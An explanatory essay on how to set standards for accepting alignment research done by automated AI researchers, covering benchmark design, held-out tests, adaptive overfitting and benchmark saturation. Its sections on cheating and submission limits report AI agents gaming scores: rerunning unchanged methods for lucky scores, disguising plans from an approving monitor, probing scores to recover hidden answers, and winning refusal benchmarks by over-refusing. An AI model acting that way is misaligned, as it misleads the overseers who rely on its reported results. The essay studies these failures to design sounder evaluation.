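# Standards for judging AI-produced alignment research: fixed in advance, or developed alongside early automated researchers

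## What is being judged, and two ways to set the standard

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. Until recently people did all of it, and they judged the results much as other scientists do, by reading papers, repeating experiments and arguing. AI agents now do part of the work. An automated researcher is an AI agent, or a team of them, that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results with little human help. Someone still has to decide what standards its results must meet to be accepted. A laboratory can set those standards before capable automated researchers exist, or it can develop them by judging the output of weaker ones and revise them as it goes.

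Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote at the start of 2026 that Claude already produced almost all research code there, ran standard evaluations mostly on its own and did most of the reading of model transcripts (Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*). In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That figure is the company's own and covers all its AI development, of which alignment is only a part. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic, for which it had studied internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that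 Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that researchers there use the models mainly as assistants, and METR cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real gain. In the filing for its stock-market listing, quoted in the newsletter *AI #193*, Anthropic warns that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

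### The parts of a standard

A standard is everything used to decide whether to accept a piece of research. It has six parts: a question, a measure, a threshold, test data, a judge and a rule for changes. An acceptance criterion is one condition in the standard that a result must meet.

Suppose an automated researcher reports that a new training method makes a language model less deceptive. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents this kind of problem in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and their choices supply most of the details for this example.

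Chen and colleagues made the question "Is the model less deceptive?" specific enough to test. They narrowed deception to a model stating something it knows to be false when pressured, and asked whether training reduces that behaviour while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

The measure turns the answer into a number. For each benchmark *b* (a set of test problems with a scoring rule), Chen and colleagues compute how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

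closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before training, and the optimum is 1. A model that scores 0.4 before training and 0.7 afterwards has closed half the gap, since 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Each automated researcher works on three to five benchmarks at once, and its overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed (the *n*th root of the product of *n* fractions). A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved therefore scores 0 overall. For example, fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0.

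The threshold sets how good a result must be. Chen and colleagues set a hard threshold for side effects, disqualifying a method, whatever its score, if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of three general capability tests lay entirely below the original model's. They ranked the methods on deception and set no pass mark. Ranking suits a search for the best method, but a laboratory that wanted to use the method on a product would also need a pass mark, which the formula does not include.

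The test data are the cases on which the measure is run. The automated researchers knew the names of the benchmarks they had to improve and the model's baseline score on each, but they never saw the test examples. Their briefing did not mention one further benchmark, which was a held-out test, meaning data or a procedure that stays hidden from the researcher being judged.

The judge is the person or system that applies the measure and reaches the verdict. Here it was mostly software. Some scorers match answers against a rule, and others use a language model to grade free-form text. A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8 also checks each method's code and blocks any method that uses benchmark data or copies behaviour from a stronger model. The automated researchers also run on Claude Opus 4.8, so the same model does the research and this part of the judging.

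The rule for changes determines what anyone may change once the work has begun. In this study, each automated researcher wrote a short paper on its method before training, and the system froze that text before any result existed. Edits to the code required new approval. These rules bind the researcher, but a complete rule would also bind the judges. It would specify whether the people who run the study may drop a benchmark that turns out to be flawed or move the capability bar, and whether they must then rescore the earlier results.

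### Two strategies

The two strategies differ in when people settle each part of the standard, what they have seen by then, and who may change it afterwards.

In the fixed approach, the writers settle every part of the standard before the work it will judge exists, and before the systems that will do that work exist. They have seen human research and earlier models, but no output from those systems. Nobody may change the standard to suit an existing result. The writers can only issue a new version for later work.

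The people setting a co-developed standard revise it in rounds, after looking at the work of weaker automated researchers. From that work they learn some of the shortcuts such systems take and some of the places where the first criteria let bad work through. Leike sketches a procedure for areas of alignment research that have no ready measure, in which people write a careful rubric, let automated researchers optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard enough to game that the automated researchers produce something interesting.

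These are the ends of a range, and different parts of a single standard can fall at different points on it. In the study of deception, for example, public benchmarks such as MASK, a 2025 test for deception, are older than the Claude model that did the research. But Chen and colleagues chose and validated their set of benchmarks for the study itself in 2026, after two of the three authors had worked on an earlier experiment with automated researchers. Much of the raw material was therefore fixed in the strict sense, but the selection was not.

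Who may change the standard could also shift over time. People currently write most of the metrics, and agents optimise against them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect agents to produce their own metrics at some point. They note that a flaw in such a metric would spread to all the research that optimises against it.

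### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and three kinds of research

How fully anyone can write down a standard depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues use a scale that Leike proposed in 2024, which runs from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, have criteria that are harder to specify, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026) points out that a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because nobody can easily check whether a clear goal has been met.

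Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write the rule they use. The harder cases are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise tasks, where criteria are unclear and human judgement is systematically flawed. At the other end are outcome-gradable tasks, whose results a program can score by an agreed measure. Much of the evidence about what AI agents can do comes from these tasks, because fuzzy tasks are hard to grade and so seldom get into benchmarks. *Benchmarking Real Work* concludes that this makes models look more capable than they are, and METR gives the same caution about its index of Anthropic's progress.

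In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, the main question is whether a crisp metric improved. Much capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able, is of this kind, as is some alignment research, such as lowering the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks or flatters its users. In normal science, evaluators ask looser questions, such as whether the experiment was well run, whether the explanation fits the rest of the data, and what it predicts. Carlsmith puts physics, biology and much alignment work here, including the finding by Betley et al. (2025) that models trained on insecure code become misaligned more generally. Evaluating this work takes judgement, but new experiments and formal proof can correct that judgement.

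Conceptual research has neither of those supports when it has to be judged, so people think about it, argue, and come to a view. Carlsmith's standard cases are philosophy and forecasting the far future. In alignment, he includes threat models, the construction of safety cases, and early proposals for supervising AI systems through debate. The category depends on how research is evaluated, not on how deep the thinking is. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because physicists could test its predictions. Research can also leave the category, as when some hypotheses about deceptive AI systems were pure argument for years until models became capable enough for experiments.

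For a "number go up" task, someone can write down all six parts before the work starts. In normal science, the measure and the threshold are partly a matter of taste. In conceptual research, there may be no test data, and the evaluation depends almost entirely on the judge. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science and a pretty weak record of evaluating conceptual research, so he is much more hopeful about automating normal science.

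But writing a standard is itself largely conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, observes that designing benchmarks and metrics is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and for purposes of automation he groups it with conceptual work. In the deception example, somebody had to decide that stating a known falsehood under pressure was the part of deception worth measuring, and no benchmark score can show whether that decision was right.

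People disagree about how much this matters. Leike agrees that automated alignment research as a whole is a hard fuzzy task, but he lists areas where researchers have made progress measurable, including the alignment of production models, which Anthropic measures with automated audits. He adds that his field spends only a very small fraction of its research time on decisions of taste. Bowkis and colleagues argue that crisp work also requires judgement calls throughout. An agent that searches for a model's failures must choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test scenario and how to interpret each transcript. Their point holds even if Leike is right about the time, since a quick decision can still determine the value of the rest of the work.

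### Proxies, and mistakes that experience may not correct

Alignment research relies on proxies, measurable things that stand in for a property people care about but cannot measure directly. The most direct test of whether a powerful AI system would do serious harm is to put it in a position to do so and watch, but that risks causing the harm.

Charlie Griffin, in a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback (Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*). Testing a drug in a petri dish avoids the risk of killing a patient, but it is less informative and may mislead. A company that wants an AI system to make money can move it gradually from a virtual trading account to a real one, learning something at each step. Griffin doubts that alignment has such steps, because nobody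 can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the model, and the safe substitutes, such as whether research looks good to human reviewers, are suspect.

So developers combine imperfect signals. OpenAI uses standard tests for known risks, monitoring of behaviour during training and deployment, and audits in which AI agents try to provoke misconduct, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説*, a Japanese summary of an OpenAI post. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and the audits uncover bad behaviour without showing how often it occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers mostly quantify failures because measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging", according to the company's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026).

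Other sciences also use proxies and accept wrong results, and they usually recover. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to give it up. Capabilities research recovers even faster. In Carlsmith's account, the training run fails and the team tries again. But if the error is in the argument that a dangerous system is safe, he writes, the developer may not get a second try.

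The clearest case is the overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of research to estimate how likely a new AI system is to be safe. The term comes from Bowkis and colleagues, who define it more narrowly as an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment may be a structured safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. It justifies deployment only if the estimated risk is low and the estimates are calibrated, so that risks put at one in a hundred come true about one time in a hundred.

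Bowkis and colleagues describe a process in which human researchers and many copies of one system, Agent N, assess its successor, Agent N+1. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. At each step, individual results may be wrong, or the assessors may combine sound results wrongly, for example by treating several papers as independent when they all rest on one unproven assumption. When the successor will do alignment research, the assessors must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the system after it. The safety estimate therefore depends partly on the standard for accepting research.

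Some wrong acceptances can still be corrected. According to Leike, Anthropic's team found training data that was making Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being evaluated, and removing it produced a model that was less aware and less misaligned. Such repairs work while people can read what the models produce and a model's mistakes do limited damage. Leike expects the move to automated researchers to be gradual, so that safeguards can develop along with the models. Griffin treats whether it will be gradual as an open disagreement, along with how much of what researchers learn from present systems will apply to superhuman ones. If capability rises in small steps, a wrong acceptance has a fair chance of being discovered in a system too weak to cause a catastrophe, but after a large jump it may be discovered only in a system capable of causing one.

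A fixed standard can go out of date, so that a newer system's result meets every acceptance criterion even though the criteria no longer track the property they stood for. When the standard is developed alongside automated researchers, the researchers and their judges can share a blind spot. Both then tend to miss the same error for the same reason, so the error never prompts a revision.

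## How a standard fixed in advance works, and what repeated use does to it

A standard fixed in advance works by having people make each decision before anyone has the information that could bias it. Judges who choose a measure after seeing the results can pick one that favors a result they already like, perhaps without noticing. Under a fixed standard, the judges first choose the measure and the threshold and hide the test data. The researcher then commits to a plan and runs the experiment, and a separate evaluator scores the outcome.

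### What each step protects against

Choosing the measure first stops judges from searching through the results for a score that went up. Any newly trained model will do a little better on some tests and a little worse on others by chance, so a judge who is free to pick the test afterwards can nearly always find an improvement.

Thresholds have to come first for the same reason, but an early threshold can still be weak. One example is the limit on side effects in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the paper version of the study behind the deception example. Each test of general ability had only 200 or 300 questions, so the confidence intervals the limit relied on were wide, and a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points to break it. On the test of instruction-following, the winning method for each of the study's ten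 alignment failures scored below the untrained model, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points, yet all ten passed. The rule can therefore exclude a collapse in ability, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but it cannot show that ability stayed the same.

Hiding the test data stops the researcher from training on the answers. In this study, a separate user account owned the hidden benchmark's files and the agents' processes had no permission to read them, so secrecy did not depend on the agents behaving well.

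A frozen plan stops the researcher from fitting the explanation to the result. In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitor compared each agent's frozen paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any way that mattered. Freezing also leaves a record of the failures. Chen and colleagues can report that their agents proposed 1,601 methods because 1,601 short papers exist. Readers need that number to judge how impressive the best method is.

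Every method gets the same computing budget (one GPU for about half an hour), so that none wins simply by using more computing power. Scoring happens out of the researcher's reach, in a separate program that tests the trained model an agent submits and returns only totals.

### Performance gap recovered

The clearest example of an old measure being used to judge new researchers comes from work on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. No such systems existed in 2023, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used two language models as an analogy in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small model stood in for the human supervisor, and a large model stood in for the system being supervised.

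Their procedure needs three trained models. They first train the small model on correct answers, and its accuracy is the weak performance. The small model then labels new examples, making mistakes as it goes, and they train the large model on those flawed labels. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance. Finally, they train a fresh copy of the large model on correct answers, which gives the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model could do with perfect supervision. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from weak performance to ceiling that the large model covers despite its poor teacher. In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025):

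PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%. If the large model reaches 70% after learning from the small one, its PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, meaning it has recovered half the gap. A large model that copies its teacher stays at 60% and scores 0, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score. With these figures, a PGR of 0.23 means an accuracy of 64.6%, and 0.97 means 79.4%. PGR is noisier when the gap is smaller. Here a one-point error in measured accuracy moves PGR by 0.05, but if the gap were 5 points, the same error would move it by 0.2.

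Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when they added a training term that encouraged the larger model to rely on its own confident predictions. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and none of their methods worked consistently across all the tasks.

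PGR is a proxy, and "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" acknowledges where its analogy to humans supervising superhuman models fails. A future system may be very good at imitating human judgement, mistakes included, while today's large models may not have learned to imitate small models' mistakes. The large models have also read a great deal of text written by people who could do these tasks, so their ability may be easier to bring out than superhuman ability would be. PGR also cannot be computed on the tasks it stands in for, which people cannot evaluate, because its formula needs correct answers to set the ceiling.

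They also disclosed that they had scored methods against the correct answers many times during development, which shows that human researchers reuse test data too. To compensate, they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks until the end.

The formula was about two years old when Anthropic gave it to automated researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to raise PGR. Two members of the team, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also worked on the 2023 paper. The experiment's small model had half a billion parameters and its large one four billion, so each training run took less than two hours. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, and shared findings and code with the others. The correct answers stayed outside the sandboxes,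 so to get a score, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR.

Each of the three datasets required a choice between two options: which of two chat answers people prefer, whether or not a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and whether or not a piece of code is correct. Wen and colleagues chose the chat data for the agents to optimise on after seeing agents solve the other two by shortcuts. Some test questions came from the same sources as the training data and some from different ones.

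For comparison, two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat data and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of work in total, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to look. Without those suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, but they still reached almost three times the human result, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers.

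The score of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and used the scores to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set a validation set in practice, meaning data for choosing between methods. They got better evidence by applying two of the agents' methods to the mathematics and coding data, where they allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics, but on code the large model trained with it did worse than the small model that had taught it. That method relied on the large model's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

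Then they tried a method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and a set of chat preferences. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account it had scored 0.78 on the original data, well below the best. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the model's own preferences too crudely, since they tried only one simple way of asking. They may be right, but a single attempt cannot settle it. They also offer a more general explanation, that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

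The same research looks like a near-complete success on the data the agents optimised on. Its results on new tasks range from strong success to failure, and it shows no detectable gain on the model people actually use. The formula was the same for the chat, mathematics and coding data.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues drew several lessons from that experience. Their August 2026 study covers ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery of the user, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in documents), invented claims, and jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, trying to repair small open models with two to seven billion parameters. The agents submitted whole trained models, whereas the earlier agents had submitted lists of predictions.

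The score for each failure was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. An additional experiment shows why the number of benchmarks matters. When a team optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

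They repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks, giving three teams one benchmark each. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winners' average change on the benchmarks they had not optimised for was within 0.03 of zero. A model can also raise its score on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing more requests of all kinds. On one of the three benchmarks, methods that failed a separate check because they refused harmless requests had closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for methods that passed. One rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

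The hidden benchmark had to test the same kind of failure, because a method that stops a model from lying under pressure won't necessarily stop it from lying on instruction. It also had to use a different domain, format or set of scenarios, so that a method could not pass by fitting the originals closely. For each of the ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

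Chen and colleagues then also used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, sending the highest scorer on to a separate audit and to tests on larger models. Because they had chosen the method by its hidden score, that score was no longer an unbiased measure of it, so they relied on the audit for the final test. The audit uses a tool called Petri, in which one AI model invents scenarios to tempt another into misbehaving over one, three or five turns of conversation. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every type of failure and conversation length, and the gains on the hidden benchmark held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

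They also audited methods from different heights of the leaderboard for two failures. Lower scores mean safer behaviour:

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard achieved nearly all of the improvement. For deception, the top-ranked method did no better than a mid-ranked one, and the lowest-ranked method with a positive benchmark score left the model more deceptive than no training did. Having tested only four methods for each of two failures, Chen and colleagues do not claim to know why the gains flatten. The benchmarks may provide no further useful information, small models may have little room left to improve, or the gains may continue too slowly for eight audits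 to detect.

### The human baseline

To compare the agents with experienced people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers, each with at least a year of work on technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method under the same rules as the agents, and they produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The study team implemented each idea and ran the training three times from different random starting points. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

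The comparison favours the agents in several ways, and the study does not present it as a direct one. The people never saw a score, so they could not fix a method that nearly worked, while the agents had feedback after every attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero, but one or two rounds of correction might have changed that. The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and more at stake, might also have had better ideas.

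For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method are both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. In that case at least, the agents' advantage seems to come more from refining an idea than from coming up with one. The agents did about as well in 30 new runs that started from the human ideas as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. These results support the division of labour that Chen and colleagues propose, in which people choose the benchmarks and agents search for methods, but they are weak evidence that agents are better researchers.

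In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for a model close to production, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tested more than 50 solutions. With about 2,400 training examples, the best one reached a notable alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the released model. But the score comes from a Petri audit, which the agent was optimising directly in this experiment, whereas the main study had kept it as an untouched final check.

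### Why the best of many scores is too high

The bias in the agents' best score is large, and it can be calculated. Suppose 150 methods are all worthless, so a model's true accuracy on some benchmark stays at 50% whichever method it is trained with. The benchmark has 200 questions, about the average in the study by Chen and colleagues. The standard error of a measured accuracy, the typical size of its random error, is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

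Most of the 150 measured scores will fall within a few points of 50%, but some will be further off. A score lands more than 2.5 standard errors too high about once in 160 tries, so a set of 150 will often include one. On average, the highest of the 150 scores is about 2.6 standard errors above the truth, which here is 2.6 × 3.5, or about 9 points. The top-scoring method therefore appears to score 59% and to have closed (0.59 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.18, or 18%, of the gap, even though it has made no real improvement. On a new set of questions, it would score around 50% again.

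The real bias in the study is probably smaller than this. The geometric mean helps because a worthless method would have to be lucky on every benchmark at once, which happens about one time in sixteen with four independent benchmarks. Combining benchmarks also reduces random error. The agents' methods also differed in quality, and when true differences are large compared with the noise, the method that looks best is usually among the best.

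Luck matters more once the agents run out of large improvements. The leaderboard score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of these runs. After that, agents were comparing variants of similar methods whose true scores differ little, so random error had more influence on the ranking. Part of the last 20% may therefore be luck, though nobody has measured how much. This would also fit the audit scores, which hardly improved from the middle of the leaderboard to the top.

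The same selection affects thresholds. In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing all ten failures at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. The easiest way to look safer is to refuse more requests, so the team set a limit in advance on how much over-refusal it would accept, with some allowance for noise. The winning model stayed within the limit by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. In a parallel run on a smaller model, the winner was exactly at the limit. If agents submit hundreds of models and the highest-scoring ones cluster near a noisy limit, the best model that passes will often be one that noise helped to pass.

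### How many questions a test set can answer

Scores from a test set are trustworthy when nobody has used that set to choose what to test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions, start from a standard result. If someone writes down *k* methods before looking at the test data, then the chance that any of the *k* measured scores is wrong by more than *ε* is at most

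2*k* · exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

where *n* is the number of test questions. To be 95% sure that one score is within 10 points of the truth, 184 questions are enough. For 150 methods written down in advance the formula asks for 435 questions, and for 1,500 methods 550. Testing many methods is therefore cheap, as long as the list exists first.

Automated researchers look at a score, change something and try again, rather than working through a fixed list of methods. This adaptive reuse breaks the guarantee, because the choice of the next method depends on results from the same questions that will be used to judge it.

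Blum and Hardt show how bad this can get with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits random lists of yes-or-no answers, about half of which score slightly above 50% by luck. The attacker then combines those lists into a new one, choosing the answer that most of them gave to each question, so that their small advantages add up. With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 submissions, a rough calculation puts the combined list at about 57%, compared with about 52% for the best of the random lists. Either would score 50% on new questions. The error of an ordinary leaderboard under this attack grows in proportion to the square root of the number of submissions.

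Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, trace part of the problem to the information that scores leak. If all the feedback a researcher has received fits into *b* bits, there are at most 2 to the power *b* possible histories, each leading to one next method. The chance of a misleading score is then at most 2 to the power *b* times as large as for a single method chosen in advance. A pass-or-fail verdict is one bit. If a score counts as misleading when it is off by more than 10 points, a test set of 2,000 questions can give about 52 verdicts before the worst-case risk of a misleading score reaches 5%. With 200 questions, that risk is already 3.7% for a method chosen in advance, and one verdict doubles it to over 7%. A full score reveals more than a verdict, up to nearly eight bits when there are 200 questions.

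This suggests releasing less information about the hidden data. Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout, which checks whether a method's performance on training data holds up on the hidden data. If it does, the procedure confirms this and reveals nothing more. If it does not, the researcher gets the hidden-data result with random noise added. Dwork and colleagues prove that a hidden set of *n* examples can be used to answer a number of such questions that grows exponentially with *n*, provided that the number of times the researcher overfits, meaning that a training result fails to hold up, grows no faster than *n* squared. For more general questions, they cite a limit from other researchers. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, no efficient procedure can accurately answer more than roughly *n* squared questions from an adversary who knows the distribution the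 data came from and chooses each question after seeing the last answer.

Blum and Hardt's procedure, the Ladder, is simpler. It announces a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. Because the researcher doesn't see small changes in score, the attack by majority vote gains almost nothing. The Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log *k* / *n*) to the power one third, which grows very slowly with the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no procedure can reduce the error below the order of the square root of log *k* / *n*. The Ladder escapes the *n* squared limit because it guarantees an accurate score only for the best method so far and gives no score for the others.

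The Ladder's guarantee covers only one stream of submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that the test data needed under the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts that submit, so five agents that share what they learn but submit from separate accounts would need about five times as much. A laboratory could avoid this by treating the team as one participant with one best score.

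None of these results guarantees much accuracy at the scale of the August study. With 150 submissions and 200 questions, the Ladder's bound, ignoring constant factors, allows an error of about 29 points out of 100. Reducing that to 4 points takes around 100,000 questions. These bounds cover the worst possible behaviour, and real competitors have usually caused far smaller errors. When Blum and Hardt examined a photo-quality competition with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions, they found little overfitting to the public leaderboard. Their explanation is that people who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new attempt clearly beats their last one are, in effect, already following the Ladder's rule.

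The evidence so far is mixed on whether automated researchers behave like those competitors. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a separate score for every benchmark after every submission, and each agent could read the others' results. This is a lot of feedback by the standards of the theory, but it also helps the research. In a test on flattery, a team whose agents could not see one another's findings closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for the full team. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be noise. If it is real, a procedure like the Ladder would protect the test set partly by slowing the agents down.

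Chen and colleagues also write that an agent which never sees test questions cannot overfit a benchmark. Such an agent cannot memorise the questions, but it can still adapt to the scores and, as the single-benchmark experiments showed, to the benchmark's style. More questions of the same kind would remove the statistical error from adaptive reuse. They would not have exposed the prompt-injection method that closed 70.9% of the gap on one benchmark, because its failure showed only on the others.

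### Cheating, and limits on submissions

After the runs, an AI monitor read the record of each of the 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every one that looked suspicious. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4% of the total. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases, agents built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark while trying to get it past the monitor, and in 8 they disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer that had to approve it. Some attempts fall into more than one category.

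Only one of the 39 cheating attempts reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that was already good. None became a method that the study reports. These counts cover only what the monitor caught, and according to the study, the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

The count also leaves out the larger effect. An agent that submits twenty slightly different methods is doing its job, but if the differences make no real difference to the model, its reported score will be too high by the same amount as if it had cheated by submitting one method twenty times. A monitor that looks for bad intentions will find nothing wrong. The only protection is to score the winning method again on data that wasn't used to choose it.

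The agents in the earlier study exploited unlimited scoring more directly. Some trained a model from many random starting points, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Others recovered some of the hidden answers by slightly changing their predictions and watching how the score moved, which they could do because they submitted predictions instead of models. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of this, and when they patched one weakness the agents found others.

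Wen and colleagues report that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the behaviour only when the limit was very tight, on the order of ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and did the same things. That fits the theory, since a few well-chosen submissions can reveal a lot about a small test set. A limit of ten would also have removed most of the feedback that lets agents search faster than people.

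The remaining option is to let agents use one set of tests freely and keep another for a single use at the end. Wen and colleagues recommend trying agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, and the hidden benchmark and audit in the August study follow the same approach. Each such test is most reliable the first time, because afterwards people know the result and may use it to choose their next method. A laboratory that strictly limits these tests to one use will need a steady supply of new ones, and for some alignment failures the supply is already short. When Chen and colleagues could not find a second benchmark to hide, they split one benchmark in two and hid one part.

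## How a fixed standard goes out of date as AI systems change

A standard can stop working as AI systems change, even if a laboratory hides its test data and uses each test only once. If models begin to pass nearly every test, the scores no longer distinguish good results from better ones. Stronger models can also expose mistakes in the tests. And a model may change in a way that alters what a test measures, for example by learning to recognise when it is being tested.

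Standards for automated alignment research are too new to have much of a track record, so most of the evidence on how standards go out of date comes from benchmarks of general ability. Like any fixed standard, these benchmarks predate the models they are used to test.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, reached its ceiling in 2026. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. It fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works.

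To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails as well as tasks that it usually solves. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that on 29 January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or longer. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR could only place its horizon between 5 and 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in April. On 8 May, 99 days after enlarging the suite, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

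Five tasks are too few to estimate an agent's success rate precisely, however often it attempts them. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to its time horizon and always failed on another third, so repeating a task adds little information. If an agent solves three of the five longest tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

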